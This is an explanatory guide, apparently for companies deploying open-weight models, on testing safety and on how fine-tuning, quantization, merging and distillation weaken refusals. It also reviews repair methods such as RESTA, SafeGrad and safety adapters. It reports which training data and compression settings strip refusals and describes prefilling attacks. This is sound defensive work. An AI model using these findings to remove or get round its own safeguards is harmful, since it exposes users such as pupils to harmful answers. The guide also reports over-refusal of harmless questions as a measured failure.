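Fine-tuned models, which many recipients end up with, had the least stable rankings. One model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination of prompts and scoring. The very safe and very unsafe models mostly kept their ranks. Agreement also varied by subject. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29) or on hate, harassment and violence (0.39). A school would care about the last two subjects, and one benchmark's ranking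 is not enough to choose a model on either.

The homework company can address much of this by choosing one definition of harm that fits its list of unacceptable outcomes and using it for every run. It should also save the judge's version and full instructions with the results. A change in the score is then more likely to come from a change in the helper.

### Using the settings that pupils will get

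A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that outcomes flipped between runs at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most predictable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the study recommends sampling at least three responses to each.

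If the helper will run at temperature 0.7, the company should test it at 0.7. Testing at 0 would give more consistent results but miss some of the answers that pupils will see. The tests should also use the same system prompt, chat template, level of compression, limit on answer length and any setting for how long the model reasons. The company can run one baseline with the developer's recommended settings and a second with its own, to separate the effect of the settings from that of later changes.

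Wrong settings can also produce misleading results without a visible error. The International Network warns that people who host models themselves may run a degraded version because of compression, software bugs or a faulty template. It recommends first trying a few questions with published results and investigating any large discrepancy. Reading some full exchanges also helps, because testers can't tell from an average score that answers are ending mid-sentence.

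The software around the model can change the test. Gringras ran six models directly and through three common arrangements for handling tasks, with 60,112 scored answers in all. Two arrangements made little difference to measured safety on average. The third split each question into smaller jobs for separate copies of the model, and measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points. In many cases the splitting removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question.

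In a separate experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open formats changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras graded the two formats differently, so the gap does not show that the model became safer or less safe. But pupils will type open questions, so a multiple-choice benchmark is a poor guide to how the helper will behave.

The averages also hid opposite effects. When the software split up the questions in a test of flattery, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. The company cannot assume that a product design that worked with one model will work with its replacement.

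### When to test dangerous capability

Refusal tests show whether a model will help with something harmful, while capability tests show how much help it could give if it stopped refusing. Capability tests require specialist questions, expert graders and often isolated computers, and a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak. For many recipients, the sensible choice is to rely on tests that a developer or government institute has already published.

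Published tests are good enough when they cover the exact version of the weights, the relevant danger, and conditions at least as favourable to the model as those in the product. For a text-only homework helper running unmodified gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's tests are good enough for biology and cybersecurity, because the company's worst-case fine-tuning went well beyond anything a pupil could do. Those tests do not cover gpt-oss-20b, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not cover GLM-5.3.

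A recipient should run or commission its own capability tests if it does any of the following:

- fine-tunes the model on specialist material about biology, chemistry or security
- gives it tools that extend what it can do, such as web search or the ability to run code
- deliberately weakens its refusals, for example for a team of security researchers
- publishes a derivative model that others can download
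- uses a powerful model whose dangerous capabilities nobody has tested

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour and capabilities even when the training data is harmless. If the homework company fine-tunes on essay feedback, a short check for unexpected gains in sensitive areas is probably enough. A company training a model on laboratory procedures needs experts to test both the original and the fine-tuned version.

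When a recipient tests a model's capability, it has to try seriously to get the model's best performance. This may mean adjusting the prompts, allowing more reasoning or trying several times. The International Network recommends making these adjustments on one set of questions and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test.

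A recipient can rely on a developer's capability tests far more than on the developer's tests with vulnerable users. A model's knowledge of pathogens stays much the same from one product to another, but the right answer to a distressed user depends on who the user is and what help is available. Even a thorough capability test therefore cannot replace the company's own tests of how the helper treats pupils.

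### Setting pass marks before seeing the results

IMDA recommends that a company set pass marks before testing begins, so that nobody can change them to suit the results. The company may revise a mark later, but it should record its evidence and reason for doing so.

IMDA recommends allowing no failures for the worst outcomes, such as encouraging self-harm. This rule is of little use unless the company also sets the number of test prompts. A helper that fails on 0.5% of prompts has a 78% chance of passing 50 prompts without a failure, a 22% chance with 300, and almost no chance with 3,000.

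For less serious outcomes, the company can set a limit on the true failure rate and work out how many failures the test can allow. If it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it can accept at most six failures in 600 prompts. Accepting 12, which is exactly 2%, would let through many systems whose true rate is higher. The homework company's marks might look like this:

| Test | Prompts | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
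|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and sexual content | 3,000 | No failures | True rate below about 0.1% |
| Other direct harmful requests | 600 | At most 6 failures | True rate below 2% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 600 | At most 20 refusals or blocks | True over-refusal rate below 5% |
| Comparison with the previous version | 590 on each | No significant increase in failures | A rise from 2% to 5% would probably have shown up |

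The numbers apply only to the kinds of prompt tested, so the company still has to make those prompts varied and realistic. It would also need pass marks for jailbreaks, languages, long conversations and tools. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses across its 1,600 prompts, on the reasoning that most users are not determined attackers. IMDA adds that even one failure on a high-stakes subject needs investigation, whatever the overall score.

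The company should not combine the scores into one figure, because a good result on hate speech would then make up for a bad one on self-harm. Gringras also found the reliability of a composite score too uncertain to use in deciding whether to release a system.

If the helper fails, the company can change the system prompt, retrain the model or adjust a filter. It should use one set of prompts while making these repairs and a fresh set to test whether they worked, because repeated adjustments can produce a helper that handles little beyond the familiar questions. People should read every failure before the company decides what to repair. Some failures will be the judge's mistakes, and a single real one may be serious enough to delay the launch.

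## What fine-tuning does to safeguards and how to limit the damage

When the homework company fine-tunes its helper on essay feedback and reruns its tests, it may find that the comments have improved but that the helper now answers some requests it used to refuse. This can happen even if every training example is harmless. Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in their 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

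Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it began listing the steps. After the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused.

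### The damage from 100 and 5,000 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the damage in Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They tested each model as released and in two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 or 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples and sent it the harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The table shows attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

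| Version | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
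| Qwen2.5, about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The extra safety training cut the attack success rate to zero, but full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the benefit. The results were similar with Dolly, another instruction collection, where 100 examples raised the rate to between 65% and 80%. A perfect score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model's refusals will survive it.

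Full fine-tuning also harmed the models' abilities more than Guo and colleagues acknowledge when they call the loss mild. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the released Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A company would probably notice such severe damage before putting the model into service.

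The LoRA results should worry a recipient more because an ordinary quality check would miss the damage. After 5,000 examples, the same Llama model still scored 65.3% on MMLU but answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Cao and colleagues got similar results with 1,600 examples from instruction collections. Their Llama model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA training and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

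*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the deliberate removal of safety training and also found that the damage depends on the training method. It depends on the model too, since some models resisted training that made others much less safe. A recipient therefore can't assume that LoRA will protect its model as well as it protected Qwen2.5.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

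A language model writes its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on what came before, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will usually continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "1." as a list. Refusal training can therefore work largely by changing the first few words, and Cao and colleagues cite several studies that describe it this way. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and similar datasets teaches a model to begin answering at once, which would weaken its tendency to open with a refusal.

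Guo and colleagues tested this by making their fine-tuned Llama models start each answer with a refusal phrase. Without any change to the weights, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. This supports the idea that the first words of an answer matter. It is weaker evidence that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal.

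Another explanation is that learning the new task changes the weights in ways that directly oppose safe behaviour. If a few training examples caused most of this conflict, removing them would solve the problem. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the released Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The attack success rate was 52.7%, lower than the 76.2% for randomly chosen examples but still very high. A different way of ranking the examples helped less, and it made the version with about 10,000 safety examples worse.

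*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the conflict by comparing the direction in which the task pushed the weights with the direction that would preserve safety. A value of −1 means the two are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The value was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all were. Conflict therefore seems to explain the effect of contaminated data better than the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

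The best-supported explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safeguards is that the model still recognises harmful requests, but this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. Guo and colleagues call this a failure of routing. Cao and colleagues tested for the recognition with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight original chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

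The difference appeared at the last position before the answer begins, where harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. Versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% for the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. The model chooses its first word at that position, so this fits well with the idea that refusals depend on the first words.

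Guo and colleagues also traced the change to the end of the model's processing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals were 11 times as sensitive to small changes in one part of the last layer, while answers to science questions were only 1.2 times as sensitive. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. A high figure is expected, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word in any model.

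The probe results have limits too. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. The study also does not show that the drift causes the loss of refusals, since something else could cause both.

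Still, there is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply make a model forget its safety training, so a recipient may be able to keep using a probe trained on the original model as a monitor. Repair may also need little data. Guo and colleagues used just ten safety examples to reverse the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones.

### Choosing and screening the training data

The kind of fine-tuning data makes a large difference to how much safeguards weaken. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven of their models with LoRA, each three times per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and a collection of programming instructions in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did no harm, perhaps because they teach a narrow skill rather than general compliance with requests.

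The same maths problems, however, raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo 2 13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage from these problems in Llama 3.1 8B, although that model's refusals survived them in Cao and colleagues' tests. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. A recipient can't treat task data as safe without testing the fine-tuned model. Essay feedback is open-ended writing in response to a request, so training on it probably has an effect more like Alpaca's than that of the maths problems.

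Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. Three runs with the same model and data but different random seeds typically varied by 5 points in harmful compliance, and sometimes by as much as 26. If training is cheap, the homework company could fine-tune several versions, keep the one that does best on its safety tests, and then confirm the choice with fresh prompts.

Screening is most useful for finding examples that are actually harmful, which a company that trains on real conversations with its users may well have. In Yi and colleagues' tests, when 5% of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave unsafe answers to 35% of harmful requests. Removing harmful examples is worth the effort, although the results with low-conflict Alpaca data show that a clean dataset is not enough to preserve a model's safeguards.

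### Adding safety examples

The simplest precaution is to mix some harmful requests, paired with safe answers, into the training data. Yi and colleagues compared this with other methods by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 4B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used 1,000 training examples, 5% to 25% of them harmful, and provided 100 safety examples for each method that needed them. They then used Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, to assess the answers to harmful requests. The table shows averages across these shares of harmful data.

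| Method | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| Leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it in use | 11.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 93.7% |

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data barely reduced accuracy. When 5% of the data was harmful, only 3.1% of answers were unsafe, but that figure rose to 37.5% when a quarter of the data was harmful. The method therefore suits a company that has already screened its data.

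The choice of safety examples matters. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to imitate the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They hoped to make the models harder to jailbreak, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. A slight rise for Llama 3 8B could have been chance. All three models also became worse at maths.

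About a third of o1-mini's answers were what the researchers call boundary examples, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply refusing. Removing these reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. That seems to favour short, plain refusals, but Kim and Kim found that stock refusal phrases encourage a model to react to risky-sounding words. The homework company would probably do best to pair plain refusals with helpful answers to harmless requests that sound risky, then test whether the model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

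### Keeping the prompt format consistent

The company should use the developer's chat template both for fine-tuning and once the helper is in service. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured appears at the end of the template, just before the answer. Refusals are already fragile at that point, and a mismatched template would add another possible cause of failure.

Keeping the system prompt the same during fine-tuning and use may not be best. One of the methods in the table leaves a safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it only when people use the model. It did better on average than mixing in safety examples, with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy. A likely reason is that the model learns the new task without learning to ignore the safety prompt. The company could easily try this, but the evidence comes from a classification task and may not carry over to long comments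 on essays.

### Limiting and redirecting changes to the weights

Guo and colleagues found that LoRA gives considerable protection when the dataset is small and less as the dataset grows. They also tried ASAM, a training method that favours weights whose exact values matter less. With 100 examples, it protected Qwen2.5 reasonably well but did little for Llama. With 5,000, it was ineffective for both released models.

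Stopping fine-tuning early can limit the damage, but much of it may happen early. Cao and colleagues checked progress during some training runs. In those that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points, nine of them in the first eighth of training. The company can save copies of the model during training and test each one, but even the earliest may refuse less than the original.

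A more direct approach is to alter any update that would make the model less safe. SafeGrad does this with a technique called gradient surgery. At each step of training, let *u* be the change to the weights that would most improve the task, and *s* the change that would best preserve the original model's behaviour on harmful requests. If the two pull against each other, so that *u* · *s* is negative, SafeGrad replaces *u* with

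*u*′ = *u* − [(*u* · *s*) ÷ (*s* · *s*)] × *s*

This removes the part of *u* that opposes *s* and leaves the rest. In a model with only two weights, for example, *u* might be (3, −1) and *s* might be (0, 2), so the task would lower the second weight and safety would raise it. *u*′ is then (3, 0), so the model still learns through the first weight, but the task no longer lowers the second. SafeGrad then adds *s* to the update, which moves the model back towards its original safe behaviour.

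In the comparison above, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 49.4% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Unlike the other methods, it worked almost as well when 25% of the data was harmful as when 5% was. But Yi and colleagues found no conflict on average in harmless data, so the surgery would have little to remove there. Any benefit for a company with clean data would come mainly from adding *s*, which resembles mixing in safety examples. SafeGrad also needs extra computation at every step.

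Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) propose AlignGuard-LoRA in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. The method splits each LoRA update into a part that affects safety-sensitive directions and a part that serves the task. It penalises large changes in the sensitive directions and overlap between the two parts. Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of safe behaviour than with ordinary fine-tuning, and task performance close to that of standard LoRA.

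The AlignGuard-LoRA paper reports tests on only one Llama 3 model and acknowledges that the method needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. The harmless prompts in its safety test were ordinary knowledge questions, so the test would reveal little about whether a model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. LoRA with a modest set of safety examples is a more practical starting point for the homework company, which can turn to the specialised methods if the fine-tuned helper fails its tests.

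### Compression

Compression can weaken refusals without any further training. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared compressed versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. Eleven of these versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular ways of reducing weights to four bits.

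Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of those eleven, although text quality barely fell or even improved. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its text-quality score rose by eight. A company that checked only text quality would probably have approved it. GGUF files with at least five bits per weight were much safer, and their refusal rates changed by less than three points. Kadadekar rejected one of the six four-bit GGUF versions and more of the two-bit ones.

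The compressed versions that lost refusals also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar used this to build a quick screen, which picked out all ten versions whose quality stayed stable but whose refusals weakened. Its settings came from the same models, so it may do worse on others. It might help a company decide which versions to test first, but it can't replace the safety tests.

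von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, tested a wider range of methods. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The table gives each compressed model's safety score as a percentage of the original model's. The score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
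|---|---|---|
| AWQ, four bits | 98% | 93% |
| GPTQ, four bits | 84% | 87% |
| SmoothQuant, eight bits | 102% | 96% |
| Pruning half the weights | 96–101% | 77–92% |
| Distillation | 84–86% | 72% |

AWQ looks safer here than in Kadadekar's results, perhaps partly because Kadadekar's largest losses came from a one-billion-parameter model. But Kadadekar also found a 16-point loss in an AWQ version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral. A combined score can also hide a loss of refusals if over-refusal falls at the same time.

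Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found practically no correlation (−0.04) between how much ability and how much safety a model kept. One pruned version of Llama kept its full safety score while its accuracy on school maths fell from 77% to 19%. Ability and safety therefore need to be tested separately. If the homework company compresses the official weights itself, a GGUF version with at least five bits is a sensible first choice, and the company should run its full safety suite on the compressed file before pupils use it.

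### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often to give one model the skills of several. There is less evidence about its effects than about the effects of quantization. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B with their base models in various proportions. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards those of the base models, while knowledge of hazardous subjects stayed about the same.

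The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. But that level of safety is of little help to a company whose users would otherwise have had the chat model's refusals. The argument also may not hold for other kinds of merge. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that merged models can behave unsafely in ways that none of their parent models do, and may be easier to jailbreak.

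The method of merging also affects safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compared several ways of combining weights to preserve safety after fine-tuning. One of them, TIES, improved safety in one experiment but sometimes made models more harmful in others. A merged model therefore can't be cleared for use just because its parent models were safe.

### Distillation and reasoning models

Many of the small reasoning models that people run at home were trained on a larger model's answers. They can learn its way of solving problems without learning its refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that DeepSeek has documented no safety training for the smaller models distilled from R1. A recipient should not assume that R1's safety results apply to a model just because it has R1 in its name.

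*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching chat models without reasoning training. On a set of harmful prompts, the average safety score was 80% for the chat models and 20% for the distilled reasoning models. Some of that gap may exist because the distilled models were never taught to refuse.

Other ways of training models to reason also had side effects. Models trained on worked examples of reasoning scored 42% on a measure of toxic language when given a neutral system prompt, compared with 18% for the chat models. They also refused 83% of harmless moral questions, up from less than 1%. A homework helper built on such a model could be ruder to pupils and also refuse to discuss the ethics questions in their coursework.

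## Restoring safe behaviour after it has been weakened

If the homework company's tests show that fine-tuning or compression has weakened the helper's refusals, the company can repair the model or start again from the original release. Some methods of repair, also called re-alignment, take only minutes on a model of seven or eight billion parameters, because the damaged model usually still recognises harmful requests and only has to relearn how to respond to them. It is harder to find out whether the repaired model now refuses too much, or refuses only the simplest harmful requests.

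### Short safety training

The simplest repair is a second, very short round of fine-tuning, in which the recipient trains the weakened model on some harmful requests paired with refusals. Guo and colleagues tried this on models whose safety they had weakened by fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca examples. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

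When the earlier fine-tuning had used LoRA, the repair barely affected ability. No score for general knowledge, reading or school science fell by more than 0.7 percentage points, and most rose slightly. Results varied more after full fine-tuning. In the versions that had started with about 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points for Llama 3.1 and 13.0 for Qwen2.5.

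This test covers only damage from harmless data, in two fairly small models, with requests in English. Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and their ability tests would probably not have revealed it, because a model is unlikely to refuse exam-style questions. They also did not check whether the repaired models still did well at the task they had been fine-tuned for. The homework company should therefore add some harmless but risky-sounding questions, with helpful answers, to its 50 refusals, and check that the essay comments are still good.

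*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a single training example, a request for ways round a security check answered with a two-sentence refusal. An algorithm chose it from 256 candidates, aiming to bring the model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's while changing its answers on the new task as little as possible. The researchers then trained each damaged model on that example ten times. The table shows attack success rates for models damaged by harmless training on summarising conversations and for models damaged by training on 100 harmful examples.

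| Model | Original | After harmless training | Repaired | After harmful training | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair lowered scores on the summarising task by at most 0.3 points. It brought every model's attack success rate slightly below its original level, but Mistral, whose refusals were weak to begin with, still answered about one harmful request in six. A short repair is unlikely to add much protection that the original release lacked.

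The training is also fast. On a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to write database queries, it took just over a minute (0.02 hours) on a graphics processor, while the only rival method that also reached 0% took 2.45 hours. Choosing the example is harder for a small company, but the results from Guo and colleagues suggest that a few dozen ordinary examples can have the same effect.

### Weight arithmetic

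A recipient can also restore refusals without training the damaged model at all. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a method called RESTA, which adds the difference between a safe and an unsafe model to the damaged one:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + *α* × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)

The aligned model is normally the original release, and the unaligned model is a copy of it that no longer refuses. Subtracting the unaligned model from the aligned one leaves roughly the change that makes the model refuse. The number *α* sets how much of that change to add.

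Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (0.8, 0.3) in the aligned version and (0.2, 0.3) in the unaligned one. The difference is (0.6, 0). Fine-tuning on essay feedback has moved the aligned weights to (0.4, 0.9). With *α* set to 0.5, the company adds (0.3, 0) and gets (0.7, 0.9). The first weight, which matters for safety, moves most of the way back to 0.8, while the second, which reflects what the model learned about essays, stays at 0.9. If *α* were 1, the first weight would overshoot to 1.0, which might make the model refuse too much or damage its other abilities. In a real model, the safety changes and the essay changes overlap, so the company would have to try several values of *α* and test each result.

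RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with methods that change few weights, such as LoRA, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The tests covered instruction following in Chinese, English and Hindi, as well as code and maths, and the models kept most of their performance. A newer method, *LSSF* (2026), adds only a small number of safety-related directions extracted from the difference, which should disturb the rest of the model less.

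The addition takes very little computing, and a recipient can reuse the same difference on every model fine-tuned from the same original. The main drawback is that the method requires an unaligned copy, which the company would have to keep away from the servers that pupils use and delete afterwards. The base model is a poor substitute, because the difference would then include everything else the developer taught the chat version.

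### Repair during compression

A company that plans to compress its model can try to restore refusals in the same step. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with the original aligned model and trains a simple classifier for each layer to distinguish the model's internal activity on harmful requests from that on harmless ones. Training the classifiers takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a seven-billion-parameter model, and they work for any model fine-tuned from the same original.

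They then compress the fine-tuned model one layer at a time, adjusting the compression settings to preserve each layer's behaviour on harmless prompts and to move its activity on harmful prompts further from the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. The compressed model is smaller, with eight-bit weights in the main tests, and refuses more often. The method needs harmful requests but not written refusals to them.

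Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning the model on Alpaca data, 0% to 20% of which was harmful. The average harmful score was 37.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Q-realign reduced it to 7.6%. The best competing method, which leaves a safety prompt out during training and adds it when the model is used, reached 12.7%. Both methods had an accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

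When a tenth of the data was harmful, Q-realign cut the score from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy fell by at most about two points. With entirely harmless Alpaca data, the score for Llama 2 fell only from 3.1% to 0.8%, because there was little damage to repair.

Repairing a seven-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. In a separate comparison on slower cards, the repair used 7 gigabytes of memory, while the fine-tuning needed 28 even with LoRA. Tan and colleagues estimate that an RTX 4090 could handle models of up to 30 billion parameters, but they tested safety only up to nine billion. A harmless question about a sensitive subject may produce activity close to the classifier's boundary, so the company should watch for new refusals of history and biology questions.

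### Targeted completion training

Some repairs teach a model to open with a refusal but do little to change what it writes once it has started answering. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that ordinary safety training has the same weakness, so the model still behaves much like its base model further into an answer.

Their method looks for places where this has happened. It needs the aligned model, its base model, and harmful requests and answers. At each point in a harmful answer, it compares the two models' scores for every possible next token and picks the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest relative to the aligned model. Training then lowers the scores of those tokens.

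At the same time, the model learns to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model, whose score for each token is

1.2 × aligned score − 0.2 × base score

If the aligned model gives a token a score of 2 and the base model gives it 5, the exaggerated version gives it 1.4. Training therefore moves the model a little further from the base model than the developer's own safety training did.

Bach and colleagues weakened the safe behaviour of three models by fine-tuning them with LoRA on the Dolly dataset, then restored it with targeted completion. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the repair lowered the harmfulness score from 25.5% to 1.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.7% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.4% to 0.3% for Llama 2 7B. The best of the three rival methods left Llama 3.1 at 8.1%, but two of them reached 0% on Llama 2, slightly better than targeted completion.

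The repaired Llama 3.1 also scored 78.1% on a school maths benchmark, up from 72.4% after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the method preserves ability in general, because Bach and colleagues used the benchmark's training questions during the repair.

The models did much worse on a harder test, the prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. After the repair, 44.5% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 69% to 73% for the rival methods and 47.4% for the original model. A recipient who looked only at the AdvBench result would therefore think the model far safer than it is. The homework company can block this attack by not letting pupils write the start of the helper's reply.

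The same training can also be used as a precaution before fine-tuning. When Bach and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 and then fine-tuned the model on Dolly, the harmfulness score was 12.3%, compared with 25.3% without it. Applying it after fine-tuning reduced the score to 1.0%, so a company would do better to apply it then. Some developers publish only a chat model, so their recipients cannot use the method because they have no base model for comparison.

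### One patch for a family of models

A company that runs several models fine-tuned from the same original may not want to repair each one separately. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) presents one small file that a recipient can attach to any of these models and remove if it causes trouble.

To make the file, they run several thousand harmful and harmless prompts through the aligned original and record its internal state just before each answer. They subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Scaled to a length of one, the result is a direction *v*, and each layer gets its own. For a layer with weights *W*, the adapter adds

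Δ*W* = *λ* × *v* × (*v*ᵀ*W*)

This strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. With *λ* set to 0.2, as in the tests on small models, a value of 5 along that direction becomes 6. Extracting the directions requires no training and no copy of the fine-tuned model, and took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for models of one to two billion parameters.

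Han and Takahashi tested the adapter, RESTA and SafetyLock on eight public models from the Llama 3.2 1B family. SafetyLock adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| Version | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
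| Eight derivatives, unrepaired | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With the adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

The adapter gave the largest gain on harmful requests, but RESTA had the same overall average and also made the models refuse slightly fewer harmless requests. SafetyLock made them refuse many more harmless requests. None of the methods restored the general ability that the derivatives had lost, although these small models scored so low on the general ability test that it is a poor measure of side effects.

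The averages also obscure that the adapter lowered the overall score of three of the eight models. In a test on larger models, the adapter raised the scores of four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.6 points on harmful requests but lowered them by 7.6 points on accepting harmless ones. This could be a bad trade-off for a homework helper that has to discuss wars and diseases.

Some of the over-refusal may come from the choice of harmless prompts. Han and Takahashi first used exam questions and questions that models often refuse by mistake. When they replaced these with ordinary Alpaca instructions, two models that the adapter had made more prone to over-refusal became less prone to it than they were before any repair.

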